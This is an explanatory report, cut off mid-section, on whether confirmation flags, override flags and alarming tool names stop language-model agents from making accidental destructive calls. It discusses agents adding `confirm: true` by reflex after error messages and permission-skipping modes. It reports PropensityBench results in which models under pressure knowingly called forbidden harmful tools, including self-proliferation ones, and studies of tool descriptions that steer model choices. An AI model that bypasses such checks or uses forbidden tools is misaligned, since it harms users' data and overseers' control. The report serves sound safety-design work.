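# Do explicit danger flags in tool interfaces prevent accidental harmful calls by language models?

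## What a danger flag is and how a language model comes to set one

A danger flag is any part of a software interface that the caller must name or set explicitly to get a hazardous effect. Programmers have used such flags for decades. For example, a command that could wipe a disk stops with an error until the user adds another option, and a function that can open a security hole has a name so ugly that it is hard to type without noticing. Designers hope that someone about to make a mistake will not take the extra step, or will notice the mistake while taking it.

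Language models now make many of these calls. An agent, meaning a language model that works towards a task by calling tools and reading their results, can restart servers, alter databases and delete storage. Toolmakers have kept the old flags and added new ones. People disagree about whether setting a flag still means anything when a model does it. The dispute is easier to follow if we first look at how a model sets a flag, because it does so in a rather different sense from a person at a keyboard.

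### A tool call, step by step

Suppose a hosting company wants to let agents delete storage volumes (virtual disks). Its engineers write a tool, `delete_volume`, that takes a volume ID and a confirmation. The tool is invented, but the format below follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools.

```json
{
  "name": "delete_volume",
  "description": "Permanently delete a volume and all data on it.",
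  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "volume_id": { "type": "string" },
      "confirm": {
        "type": "boolean",
        "description": "Must be true for the deletion to run."
      }
    },
    "required": ["volume_id"]
  }
}
```

This is a tool schema, the machine-readable description of a tool's name, purpose and parameters. The client (the program that runs the model) fetches the schema from the company's server and adds it to the model's input. The schema is the model's only source of information about the tool, apart from anything it learned in training.

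A user now asks the agent to free some disk space. The model can act only by writing a tool call, which is structured output that names a function and fills in its arguments, here `delete_volume` with `{"volume_id": "vol-17", "confirm": true}`. The client sends the call to the server. The server's code checks that the arguments fit the schema and that `confirm` is true, and then deletes the volume. The server returns a result, perhaps "Deleted vol-17", and the client adds it to the text the model reads before writing its next step.

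The confirmation is a word or two of output that the model writes in the same call as the volume's ID. The server receives the value but not the reasons for it, so a model that has listed the files on vol-17 and found only old logs sends the same `true` as a model that has filled in the field without checking the volume.

If the model leaves out `confirm`, the server refuses the call and returns the refusal to the model as text. Under the standard, errors that arise in a tool should appear inside the result, because otherwise the model could not see them and correct itself. One of the standard's own examples is a message that names a missing argument. The Model Context Protocol page on tools describes such errors as feedback with which a model can retry "with adjusted parameters". This is useful for a badly formatted date, but when the confirmation is missing, the same feedback identifies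 the one change that will make the call succeed. The model may respond by checking the volume, or it may add `"confirm": true` and send the call again.

If the engineers had made `confirm` a required argument, every well-formed call would include it, and nearly every call would set it to `true`, since a call with `false` wouldn't carry out the action. Leaving it optional at least lets the model make a first attempt without it.

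Many agents work mostly through a shell, a general tool that runs whatever command line the model writes. The tool's schema describes one string and lists no flags. A model that writes `--force` got it from its training data, a help page it looked up, or the error message from its last attempt.

### Override flags, confirmation parameters and warning names

An override flag is an option that switches off a protection. By default, GNU's *rm*, the usual Linux command for deleting files, won't delete the root directory and everything beneath it. The option `--no-preserve-root` removes that protection, and GNU advises against it "unless you really want to remove all the files on your computer". The default guards against typing errors. GNU's *Treating / specially* gives the example of a user who runs `rm -rf / tmp/junk`, where a stray space after the first slash makes the root directory a target.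 Deleting the root directory has so few legitimate uses that the default inconveniences almost nobody.

The far more common `rm` flag `-f`, or `--force`, stops the program from prompting and also makes it ignore files that do not exist. Someone who uses it only to avoid complaints about missing files therefore loses the prompts as well. A reader can infer very little from seeing `-f` in a command, but much more from seeing `--no-preserve-root`, which has one rarely needed function.

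A confirmation parameter is an argument that states that the caller means the call, like `confirm` in the invented tool. A familiar relative is `-auto-approve` in Terraform, a program that creates and destroys cloud infrastructure from configuration files. Normally `terraform apply` works out a plan, shows it and asks for approval. As HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains, `-auto-approve` skips the question, and this covers the deletion of resources too. (One could call it an override flag, since it switches off a prompt. The border between the two devices is loose, and not much hangs on it.)

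Terraform also shows how a confirmation can become routine. Its `-json` flag, which produces machine-readable output, works only with `-auto-approve` or a saved plan file. A caller may therefore set `-auto-approve` just to get that output, regardless of whether the plan is dangerous. If the caller passes a saved plan instead, Terraform treats that as approval and performs only the operations in the file. This is a plan-bound confirmation, meaning one that is valid only for listed effects or a named target.

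The last device is the warning name, which is a function, parameter or variable name that states the hazard. React, a JavaScript library for building web pages, normally treats text as plain text, so a malicious comment on a page cannot run as code. The property that inserts raw HTML without this protection is named `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`. React does not refuse to insert the HTML or require a second option, but the programmer has to write the word "dangerously" to use the property. All the protection comes from that word's effect on the programmer or on a colleague who later reviews the code.

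### Flags that a person sets and flags that the model sets

Coding agents have their own danger flags, which are easy to confuse with the ones above. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. Docker's *YOLO Mode* (2026) lists equivalents in other agents: `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox` in OpenAI's Codex, `--yolo` in Google's Gemini CLI, and `--allow-all` in GitHub's Copilot CLI. A person sets such a flag when starting the agent, or switches the mode on during a session, and after that the agent acts without asking for permission. The flag reflects that person's decision about how much to trust the agent, and people make that decision mostly because dozens of permission requests per task wear them out.

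This report is about flags that the model writes inside a call, but these interact with flags that the developer sets. Docker points out that when a developer skips permissions, the last human check before an action disappears. A flag inside the tool may then be the only thing in the interface that distinguishes a deletion from a directory listing.

Another option or an environment variable can also set a flag. In gcx, a command-line tool from the monitoring company Grafana Labs, `--yes` makes the delete command set `--force`, according to the company's design document *Confirmation and Safety*. So does the environment variable `GCX_AUTO_APPROVE`, which someone can set once for a whole session. Neither turns on `--include-managed`, the separate option for acting on resources that other software, such as Terraform, manages. The designers evidently thought that a general "yes" should not cover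 those resources. Prisma, which makes database software, has tried to tie the model's flag back to a person by requiring a variable that contains the user's consent.

### Why designers want flags

gcx is also the best-known recent example of the case in favour. Grafana released it as a preview in April 2026 and, as Grafana Labs' *gcx* (2026) announced, for general use in July. It detects when an agent such as Claude Code or Cursor is running it, and it ships a catalogue of its own commands and flags, so that an agent can look them up instead of relying on stale training data. In Grafana Labs' *Get observability in the terminal, for you and your agents* (2026), the company wrote that an agent can find the destructive commands in this way, and that these "require explicit confirmation to reduce agent mistakes". That half-sentence is the whole argument, and Grafana offers no figures for the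 reduction.

*Destructive operation confirmation as agent guardrail*, an entry in the software design catalogue sysdesign-wiki, describes a design in which a command marked as destructive fails unless the call includes a confirmation flag. An agent that has read about this requirement must decide whether to include the flag while planning the call, so it cannot delete something by accident. The flag also stays in the record of the agent's work, where a reviewer can find it. The toolmaker only has to add one label per command and one check when the command runs. According to the wiki, the flag gives no protection if the agent is set up to confirm everything.

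A danger flag can make the record of an agent's commands easier to review, even if it prevents no harmful calls. agentfirstcli, a set of design principles for command-line tools used by agents, observes that `rm -rf /var/data/uploads` and `ls /var/data/uploads` look alike to the software that supervises an agent, because both are shell commands that return output. A reviewer with hundreds of commands to check would rather search for one agreed word than keep a private list of dangerous patterns. But the reviewer will find the command only after the deletion unless someone reviews calls before they run.

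The CLI Agent Spec, a proposal that lists 73 ways in which command-line tools fail agents and 155 requirements to remedy them, contains a fuller version of the design. API Evangelist (2026) describes a proliferation of such proposals in an area where standards had mostly failed to take hold. The spec's entry on destructive commands, *Side Effects & Destructive Operations*, starts with the problem of ambiguous commands. For example, `tool clean` might remove temporary files or all the data, and `tool reset` might restore the settings or wipe the database. The entry proposes a `--confirm-destructive` flag, along with a declared danger level for each command and a dry run, which reports what a command would do without doing it. An agent should do the dry run, check that the scope is what it expected, and only then send the real command with the flag.

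If the flag is missing, the proposed error message gives the name of the resource at risk, the danger level, and the instruction "Pass --confirm-destructive to proceed". An agent can use the resource name to confirm its target, but it can also use the instruction to get past the check.

The proposal gives little credit for a bare flag. On its scale from 0 to 3, a tool with a confirmation prompt or a `--yes` option but no dry run scores 1. CLI Agent Spec's *Requirements Index* requires command authors to provide a danger level and a dry run for every destructive command, but lets applications choose whether to enable `--confirm-destructive`. In May 2026, the index added another optional rule that makes dry runs the default for destructive commands.

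Yet the same entry also recommends that the harness, the software around the model, supply the confirmation flags automatically. The flag represents a real check if the harness first asks a person or applies a policy. But if the harness simply adds the flag to every call, the result still records `"confirmed": true` even though nobody has made a choice. Grafana's safety document similarly has gcx approve its own prompts whenever an agent is running it, on the grounds that agents cannot answer prompts in a terminal, although Grafana Labs' *Agent Mode* lists this behaviour as not yet implemented. Both projects aim to make the agent choose deliberately and to keep it from getting stuck, but these aims conflict because a confirmation step is designed to stop the agent.

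### How destructiveHint differs

MCP's `destructiveHint` resembles a danger flag but is not one. It is a note that a tool's author can attach to the tool, and a value of true means that the tool may make destructive changes rather than only add things. The default is true, so if the note is missing, a client should assume that the tool may be destructive unless it is marked as read-only.

The hint labels the tool but doesn't require anything from the caller. If the hosting company added it to `delete_volume`, the model would write the same call as before, with no extra argument. The hint is meant for the client, which might show the user a warning before it sends the call. If the client waits for the user's answer, it adds an external approval, which is a check by a person or by separate software that the model cannot supply itself. But clients don't have to do any of this. In a 2026 post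 on the Model Context Protocol blog, the maintainers wrote that such notes "aren't enforcement". A server can falsely label a destructive tool read-only, many servers ship without any notes, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults.

`destructiveHint` also differs from a flag in that it belongs to the tool, so it has the same value for an empty test volume and for the disk that holds the company's customer records. A flag belongs to a single call, so the caller could, in principle, include it after looking at the target and omit it otherwise.

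### Two questions

Accidental harmful calls are damaging calls that the user did not want and no attacker induced. The designers' argument makes it plausible that danger flags reduce such calls, but does not settle the question. For instance, a model that mistakes a live database for a test copy may set the flag because it believes no real data is at risk. Good evidence would compare the same tool with and without the flag, on tasks where a model sometimes makes mistakes.

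A model sets a danger flag by reflex when it does so because the flag usually makes the call succeed, without checking whether the hazard applies. Whether models learn to do this is a separate question from whether flags prevent accidental harmful calls. A model might set flags by reflex nine times in ten and still be stopped by the flag requirement the tenth time, and a model that considered every flag carefully could still delete the wrong volume because it had misread which one was in use.

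A reviewer can't tell from an agent's log whether the model set a danger flag by reflex or by choice. A log full of `"confirm": true` could come from a model that checked every volume or one that checked none. To tell which, a tester has to keep the flag the same, vary whether the hazard is real, and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

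## What a flag can stop in principle

A danger flag stops a harmful call only if the error behind the call also makes the caller omit the flag. Psychologists who study accidents draw a distinction that helps identify which kinds of error do this.

### Slips and false-belief errors

*The Design of Everyday Things* (Norman, 2013) divides human error into slips and mistakes, a classification Norman developed with the psychologist James Reason. A slip happens when someone intends one action and performs another, as when Norman poured milk into a cup of coffee and then put the cup in the refrigerator. A mistake happens when someone does what they planned, but the plan or goal is wrong. Some mistakes come from misunderstanding the situation, as when the fuel for a Boeing 767 was calculated in pounds instead of kilograms and the plane had to make an emergency landing. A false-belief error is a mistake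 of this kind, an intended action based on a wrong belief, such as the belief that a live database is a test copy.

A request for confirmation can catch one of the two kinds of error but may miss the other, as Norman shows with two examples of accidentally closing a window. In the first, a writer trying to type a capital W presses Command-W, the shortcut for closing a window, instead of Shift-W. The writer expects a letter, sees a dialog box and notices the slip. In the second, the writer wants to close a window of scratch notes, but a different window is active. The writer expects a dialog box, accepts it unread and loses the work. Microsoft's guidance on confirmations similarly warns designers that users who have just asked for an action will want to proceed unless they clicked by accident.

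In January 2018, an employee in Hawaii sent the public a false missile alert. UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020) counts this as a mistake from the employee's point of view, because the employee meant to send the alert. A confirmation step could hardly help, since the employee only had to confirm what they already intended to do. The software also made slips, or unintended actions, more likely. The US Federal Communications Commission criticised it for using the same confirmation sequence in drills and real alerts, and for letting one person both issue an alert and confirm it.

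We can sort a language model's errors in the same way if "intention" means only the plan the model is following. Suppose that an agent at the hosting company from the previous section plans to list the files on vol-17 but writes a call to `delete_volume` instead. Listing files needs no confirmation, so the model will probably leave out `confirm`, and the server will catch the slip by refusing the call. Now suppose that the agent plans to delete vol-17 on the false assumption that it is a test copy, when it holds customer records. Deletions need `confirm`, so the agent sets it to `true`, as its plan requires, and the server deletes the records.

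As a rough rule, a bare flag can catch slips but not false-belief errors, though there are exceptions on both sides. An agent that means to delete vol-17 but writes vol-71 has made a slip, but it will still set the flag because deletion is the action it intended. Norman calls this a description-similarity slip, the right action on the wrong object. It becomes more likely the more the objects resemble each other, so it is especially likely with cloud resources that have near-identical IDs.

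A flag can correct a false belief about what a command does. An agent might run `tool reset` believing it restores the settings, when it actually wipes the database. If the command fails with an error that `--confirm-destructive` is required, the agent can see that the command is destructive. But the same error appears for every target, so it can't correct a false belief about which database the command will wipe.

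False-belief errors are also hard to notice afterwards. Norman points out that actions that follow from a wrong plan are all consistent with it, so checking them one by one can add confidence in the plan. An agent that deletes vol-17 because of a false belief expects to read "Deleted vol-17", so that message doesn't alert it to the error.

### A flag as a filter

The tool blocks a call unless the caller sets the flag, so the flag helps only if the caller sets it less often on mistaken calls than on intended ones.

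Suppose a caller makes *M* mistaken calls and *N* intended ones, and sets the flag on a share *p* of the mistaken calls and a share *q* of the intended ones. The flag stops *M* × (1 − *p*) mistaken calls and blocks *N* × (1 − *q*) intended ones. The following figures are invented and assume 1,000 destructive calls, of which 20 are mistaken, with no second attempts.

| Flag set on mistaken calls (*p*) | Flag set on intended calls (*q*) | Mistaken calls stopped, of 20 | Legitimate calls blocked, of 980 |
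|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 1 | 49 |
| 30% | 95% | 14 | 49 |
| 30% | 99% | 14 | about 10 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the flag stops one mistaken call, but cancelling 5% of all calls at random would do the same. Mistaken calls make up 2% of the total before the flag and 2% of the calls that run with it. In the second row, their share of the calls that run falls to about 0.6%, because the model leaves the flag out far more often when it is making a mistake.

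Blocking a legitimate call also does harm, even if it only causes a delay. In the second row, the flag blocks 3.5 legitimate calls for each mistaken one it stops, so it is worth having if a harmful deletion does more than 3.5 times as much harm as a blocked call, which is surely true for a customer database. In the first row the ratio is 49 to 1, the same as for removing the tool altogether, which would stop all 20 mistaken calls and block all 980 legitimate ones. A flag that the model sets equally often on both kinds of call is therefore worth having only when removing the tool would be better still, such as when a deletion could ruin the company.

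The useful quantity is therefore the gap between *p* and *q*. Setting the flag often proves little by itself, because a model that sets it on 98% of all calls could still omit it on most of the mistaken ones.

### Retries and error messages

Agents seldom give up after one refusal. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of setting the flag on each attempt at a mistaken call. If it tries only once, the flag would stop 12 of the 20 mistaken calls. If it makes up to three independent attempts, the chance that it sets the flag at least once rises to 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%, and the flag would stop only about four of the 20.

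Retries also get the legitimate calls through. If each attempt has a 95% chance of success, fewer than one of the 980 would remain blocked after three attempts. The toolmaker will therefore hear hardly any complaints about the flag, even though by then it is preventing little harm.

Assuming that attempts are independent probably overstates how many calls the flag stops, because the model reads the refusal before it tries again, and a refusal such as "Missing argument: confirm must be true" is in effect an instruction to set the flag. If this raises the chance of setting the flag to 95% on the second attempt, the overall chance rises from 40% after one attempt to 97% after two, and the flag stops fewer than one of the 20 mistaken calls on average.

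Specific error messages are still good practice in most other cases. Barking Iguana's *Designing Safe Tool Schemas for an Agent Action Group* (2026), a guide to building tools on Amazon's Bedrock platform, recommends them so that an agent can correct itself. If a refund fails because the amount exceeds the order total, an error message giving that reason provides a fact about the order that the model lacked, and the model can then ask the customer for the right figure. But "Confirm must be true" only shows the model how to get the call accepted, and gives it no information about the volume that would help it judge whether the call should be accepted.

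The toolmaker could improve the refusal by including the facts that vol-17 belongs to a running billing service and received new data two minutes ago. The toolmaker could also end the attempt. Barking Iguana explains that a tool on Bedrock can return either a "reprompt", which sends the message back to the model so it can adjust the call, or a "failure", which stops the call. Hiding the flag's name is a weaker remedy because the model may already know it.

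The toolmaker can also reveal the flag value that lets a call through, even before the model's first attempt. Anthropic's *Define tools* describes an option to attach sample inputs to a tool, which show the model, among other things, when to include optional parameters. If every sample call to `delete_volume` contains `"confirm": true`, the model has no reason to treat the confirmation as more than part of the format.

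A refusal can still help if it leads the model to check the volume. Suppose a flag causes 12 of the 20 mistaken calls to fail at first. If the model then inspects the target in six of those cases and recognises its error each time, those inspections save six volumes, even if the model resends the other six calls with `confirm` added.

### Fields that the model has to fill

So far, the model could leave the flag out. Some output formats remove that choice.

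A language model writes its output in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and can normally choose any token at each step. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* explains that strict mode limits this choice to tokens that keep the call valid under the tool's schema. For example, the model cannot send the word "two" where the program needs the number 2.

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* recommends always using strict mode, which in OpenAI's version requires the schema to mark every field as required. The hosting company's `delete_volume` would break that rule because its `confirm` field is optional. OpenAI's Responses API, which its newest models need for tool calls, tries to convert schemas to the strict form unless the developer opts out. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* adds that the model will return a value for each parameter. To imitate an optional field, an engineer must allow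 the value `null`, meaning "nothing here".

The hosting company could comply most simply by making `confirm` a required boolean, but the model would then set it to `true` in nearly every call. Allowing `null` is slightly better because the model could again make a first attempt without confirming.

The extreme case is a required field with one legal value. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists constants and fixed sets of booleans among the supported schema features, so an engineer can write a schema that accepts only `true`. Once the model has begun a call to the tool, it can write nothing else in that field. Both *p* and *q* are therefore 100%, as in the last row of the table, and the flag stops no calls. Every log entry will contain `"confirm": true`, and a reviewer will learn from this only that the schema required it.

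A model can still decline to call the tool. Anthropic notes that if Claude refuses a request for safety reasons, the refusal takes precedence over the schema. But an agent that believes it is deleting a test copy has no reason to refuse. Both companies' interfaces also let a developer force a call to a named function, although Anthropic's newest models reject this setting. According to Anthropic, Claude models that accept it skip their thinking and begin the response with the tool call. If the flag were also fixed at `true`, the model would choose only which volume to delete.

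Anthropic's strict mode, unlike OpenAI's, allows optional fields, but only 24 across all the strict schemas in a request. Anthropic advises developers who run into the limits to make parameters required where possible. A request can have up to 20 strict tools, so if each had one optional confirmation field, these would use 20 of the 24 optional parameters. An engineer trying to reduce the number of optional fields might well start by making them required.

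OpenAI's guide sensibly advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the developers already know. This would rule out a flag whose only acceptable value is `true`, because the developer already knows that value.

### What the caller must know

A confirmation can demand more than a boolean. The table compares six designs for `delete_volume` by what the caller must supply.

| Design | What the caller must supply | What it can catch | What gets past it |
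|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | `true` | A deletion that the caller never meant to request | The wrong target, by slip or false belief |
| Typed target name | The volume's name as well as its ID | A name and an ID that don't match | A live volume with an uninformative name |
| Free-text reason | A plausible sentence | A false belief, if someone checks the sentence before the call runs | Any error, if nobody checks |
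| Plan-bound confirmation | The effects that the caller expects | Effects that differ from the expected ones | Effects that the caller has listed correctly but misunderstood |
| Dry run, then a one-time token | A token from the preview | A deletion without a preview | A token copied from a preview that the model ignored |
| External approval | Nothing beyond the call itself | Any error that the approver can recognise | Errors that the approver shares or overlooks |

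Website designers use typed names to interrupt a habit. For particularly dangerous operations, *Confirmation dialog* advises them to require an unusual action, such as typing a word into a box, as MailChimp did before deleting a mailing list. Typing takes a person time and attention, but a model can write a word about as easily as it writes `true`, so the value of the design depends on what the tool requires it to write. If the tool requires the volume's ID twice, an agent that has confused vol-17 with vol-71 can repeat its error. If the tool requires the ID and the name, the server can refuse the call because "vol-71" and "old-logs" don't match. The agent may also have to look up the name, and "billing-live" would strongly suggest that the volume isn't a test copy, though a name like "main" would give no hint.

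A required `reason` field makes the model state the belief behind the call. Anthropic suggests asking for a short explanation or the supporting evidence, because a field that asks for step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal. The order of the fields might matter too. If `reason` comes after `confirm`, the model has already written `true` before it gives its reason, so putting `reason` first could let it influence the confirmation. OpenAI's structured outputs follow the order of the schema, and Anthropic's put required fields before optional ones.

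An agent with a false belief would write a sincere and relevant but wrong statement, such as "vol-17 is an unused test copy", in either position. A person or program could easily check the statement against the company's records, but the server would need that check to happen before the deletion. Requiring a field can make matters worse because the model will always try to fit the schema, and OpenAI warns that this can lead it to make things up when the input is unrelated to the schema. For example, a model might fill in a required field for the date of the last backup even if no backup exists.

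Pan, in *Tool Schema Design Is Your Blast Radius*, recommends a deletion tool that does a dry run by default. The first call returns the number of records that would be deleted and a sample of them. To delete anything, the model must make a second call with the dry run switched off and a token from the first. Pan correctly argues that this stops a model from accidentally deleting records in a single call, and the preview gives the model some evidence of what it would delete. But a model can copy the token into the second call without considering the preview, much as it can add `"confirm": true`.

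**Plan-bound confirmations.** These can ask for the evidence itself. The hosting company could require a call like this one:

```json
{
  "volume_id": "vol-17",
  "expected_files": 41208,
  "expected_service": "billing-live"
}
```

The server would compare these values with the volume and refuse the call if they differed. A model that guessed would almost certainly fail, so it has to look up the values first. It then has to write "billing-live" in the same call that deletes the volume it has mistaken for a test copy. If another program has added files since the model looked, the file count won't match and the call will fail. A saved Terraform plan is weaker in this respect, because the caller can pass the file along without reading it.

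Even this cannot force the model to draw the right conclusion. Norman describes a family driving to a ski resort who saw more and more signs for Las Vegas casinos. They had missed a turn, but they decided that Las Vegas must advertise a long way off, and they lost four hours. An agent could similarly explain away the name "billing-live" by deciding that someone had copied it along with the data. The error message for a wrong count should also not include the correct number, since the model could paste it in and try again.

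**External approval** is the only one of the six designs that brings in knowledge from outside the model. In the Bedrock version that Barking Iguana describes, the agent returns the intended call and its arguments, and nothing runs until the user approves. A user who knows that vol-17 holds the customer records can catch the agent's false belief that it is an "unused test copy", but a user who sees only the agent's description may well accept it. A second checker doesn't guarantee that the error is caught either, because, as Norman observes, people tend to take less care when they know someone else will check their work, and the checker trusts them in turn.

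The approver can also be a program. In Barking Iguana's example of a refund tool, the server looks up the order, checks that it belongs to the logged-in customer, and refuses if the company has already refunded it. The customer's identity comes from the login session, not from the model. The hosting company could likewise refuse to delete any volume that a running service is using. If both volumes were in use, this rule would stop both the agent that wrote vol-71 by accident and the agent that mistook vol-17 for a test copy. The rule doesn't depend on a flag, but it covers only the hazards that the engineers thought of.

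For mistakes a flag doesn't stop, Norman considers an undo command perhaps the most powerful way to limit the damage, and List Apart's *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo* urges designers to offer one whenever users could throw away their work. If the hosting company kept deleted volumes for a week, someone could still restore a volume after an agent set `confirm` on it believing it was the right one to delete. Emails and payments are much harder to reverse.

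## Experiments that change a tool's name or description

A warning in a tool's name can prevent harmful calls only by influencing the model that reads it. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect by offering twelve models the same dangerous tool under an alarming name and under a harmless-sounding one. On average, the models used the tool in 64.2% of tests when it had the harmless-sounding name and in 46.9% when it had the alarming one.

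### One forbidden tool, two names

Each test gives a model a job, a task and a set of simulated tools. In one scenario, the model works as a cryptography specialist and must audit an encryption gateway. Most of the tools only look up information, but two can finish the task. One is safe, and the other is forbidden and gets the same result by harmful means. The forbidden tool takes no arguments, so any model willing to use it can do so.

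Every correct call to the safe tool returns an error, with the explanation that the fault is in the software behind the tool, not in the call. The model can try again, give up, or use the forbidden tool.

Meanwhile, the researchers send the model up to twelve messages, each more insistent than the last, from senders who rise in rank from automated systems to board members. Each test uses one of six kinds of pressure, such as an approaching deadline, mounting financial losses, or the prospect that the company will replace the model. The model gets up to twelve turns before the first message and up to twelve more after each message, so a run can last 156 turns. A single call to the forbidden tool ends the run and counts as a failure.

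The 979 scenarios cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and "self-proliferation", which includes attempts by an AI system to copy itself or gather resources. With six kinds of pressure for each scenario, this makes 5,874 tests.

In one example, the forbidden tool gives access to system logs. Its alarming name is `force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access`, and its harmless name is `enable_direct_log_access_mode`. Under both names, the system prompt (the model's initial standing instructions) identifies the tool and describes the damage it would do. But the prompt also states that the tool would achieve the same immediate result and urges the model to complete the task.

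The table shows how often each model used the forbidden tool at some point in a run. The last column gives the reduction relative to the score with the harmless name.

| Model | Alarming name | Harmless name | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 10.5% | 40.3% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.2% | 47.1% | 74% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 15.8% | 59.3% | 73% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 22.9% | 48.5% | 53% |
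| OpenAI o3-mini | 33.2% | 50.8% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 46.1% | 61.4% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.4% | 61.9% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.5% | 83.7% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.0% | 74.6% | 9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 75.2% | 80.0% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 77.8% | 78.6% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.0% | 84.3% | 6% |
| Average | 46.9% | 64.2% | 27% |

The effect varies very widely around the average. If a toolmaker doesn't know which model will call a tool, giving it an alarming name might bring a reduction of three quarters or almost none.

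General caution alone doesn't explain this spread. Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen 2.5 32B and o3-mini all used the harmlessly named tool in 47% to 51% of tests, but they used the alarmingly named one in 12%, 23% and 33%, respectively.

### The effect before any pressure

Few real agents receive twelve increasingly desperate messages from management, so it would be useful to know what the name does without them. The main results include a score without pressure only for the alarming name, which averages 18.6%. However, the appendix gives the share of each model's failures that came before the first pressure message, under both names. Multiplying this share by the model's total score gives an estimate for the harmless name of about 33% on average. (The same calculation for the alarming name comes within about one percentage point of the published scores, so the method seems sound.)

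The alarming name therefore reduced use of the tool by roughly 43% before any pressure message, compared with 27% by the end. For Claude Sonnet 4, the estimated rate is 21% with the harmless name and 3.6% with the alarming one. Even for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the rates differed slightly at first, at about 6% and 4%, but the difference had almost vanished after twelve messages.

The effect probably wears off because a run gives the model many chances to use the tool, much as retries weaken a confirmation flag. In the runs that ended in failure, the alarming name delayed the failure slightly. Models failed at pressure level 2.5 on average under the alarming name and 1.5 under the harmless one, after trying the safe tool an average of 2.9 and 2.1 times, respectively.

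The name also had less effect in cybersecurity, the field closest to everyday computer operations. It reduced the average score there by about a fifth, from 70.0% to 55.5%, compared with about a third in biosecurity. The most responsive models' cybersecurity scores still fell sharply, from 46.2% to 16.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 72.4% to 31.3% for o4-mini.

### Why a name would matter to a model that knows the rule

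When the researchers asked the models directly whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, the models answered no in more than 99% of cases, so the alarming name added no information that they couldn't already state.

Sehwag and colleagues take this as a sign of "shallow alignment", meaning that the models avoid harm by reacting to words that sound harmful instead of reasoning about consequences. A toolmaker could find the same result encouraging. The system prompt contained the long warning under both names, and adding a few alarming words to the tool's name still prevented many of the calls that the warning alone had not. Both readings can be right, because a model may respond to a name for shallow reasons and cause less damage as a result.

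The position of the words could also matter. A model reads the system prompt once, at the start, but it has to write the tool's name in the call. The experiment can't separate the effect of position from the effect of wording, because the same alarming phrase never appeared in two places.

The name also may not explain the whole effect. The paper states that the tool's function and the warnings about it stayed the same. But the appendix lists two names and two descriptions for each forbidden tool, and one of the descriptions is neutral while the other is "implying harm or danger". If the researchers changed the description along with the name, they measured the combined effect of both. This matters less to tool developers, who can write both, than to people studying why models behave as they do.

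### From a forbidden tool to a danger flag

The benchmark tests whether models under pressure will knowingly use a tool after reading that it is forbidden and why. Accidental harmful calls are different because the agent thinks the call is fine. If an agent has mistaken a live volume for a test copy, a name like `permanently_destroy_volume` would not correct the mistake, and neither would a bare flag. If the agent has misunderstood what a command does, such a name might have an even larger effect than in the benchmark, because it would supply a missing fact.

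The researchers also renamed a whole tool rather than a flag inside a call. A model can avoid a tool by choosing another one, but it usually encounters a flag later, when it has already decided on the action and is filling in the details, or when it has just received an error message listing what is missing. Whether an alarming parameter name would still change the model's decision at that stage is an open question. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, so their individual scores are a poor guide to current models.

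The most serious gap is that the benchmark includes no legitimate calls to the forbidden tool. A model that avoids the tool altogether therefore gets a perfect score, but real deletion tools have proper uses. If an alarming name prevented 27% of the hosting company's 20 mistaken deletions, or about five, it might also prevent 27% of the 980 legitimate ones, or about 265. As with a flag, the name's value depends on the difference between these two rates, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

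### Wording that draws models towards a tool

Models' choices between tools depend heavily on wording even when neither tool is dangerous. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) took test questions that each came with one suitable tool and added a copy that worked identically but had an edited description. They ran each question with the tools in both orders because order had a large effect. When the two descriptions were the same, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in only 13.6%.

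The most effective single edit added a sentence claiming that the tool was the best for its purpose and "should be called whenever possible". GPT-4.1 then used the edited copy in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B also used the edited copy nearly eight times as often as the original. Adding a note that the tool was "actively maintained" led GPT-4.1 to use the edited copy more than four times as often as the original, but the ratio for Qwen was less than two to one. The words "Developed by Google" increased use only by GPT-4.1. Rewriting the description in a professional or casual tone had very little effect. When the researchers combined six of the effective edits, both models used the edited tool more than eleven times as often as the original.

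All these edits advertised a tool, and the study didn't test any warnings. It shows that models respond to wording in general, which makes it more plausible that they respond to warnings too.

OpenAI's o4-mini appears in both experiments. Of the ten models that Faghih and colleagues compared, it was the most easily swayed by a confident sentence, using the edited tool in 87.2% of cases and the original in none. It also had the largest gap between names in PropensityBench, at 43.5 percentage points. This is only one model, but its results suggest that a strong reaction to alarming names may be part of a broader sensitivity to wording. If so, praising a tool in its description could undo much of the benefit of giving it a frightening name.

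Both experiments gave the model an alternative, and a warning name probably works best when there is one. Suppose the hosting company added `archive_volume`, which frees disk space but keeps the data. An agent that avoided the deletion tool because of its alarming name could then archive the volume and still complete its task. Without `archive_volume`, it would have to delete the volume or report failure, which agents are under some pressure not to do. The order effect suggests that the company should also list `archive_volume` first, which takes no extra work, though the effect might be smaller when the two tools do different things.

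### How the schema format weakens safety judgement

A danger flag usually sits inside a tool schema, and the schema's format may itself make models less careful. *Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the known puzzle that models refuse harmful requests less often as agents than as chatbots. Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of a set of harmful requests as a chatbot, but 3% when the researchers added an agent's role description, instructions and tool schemas to the same requests.

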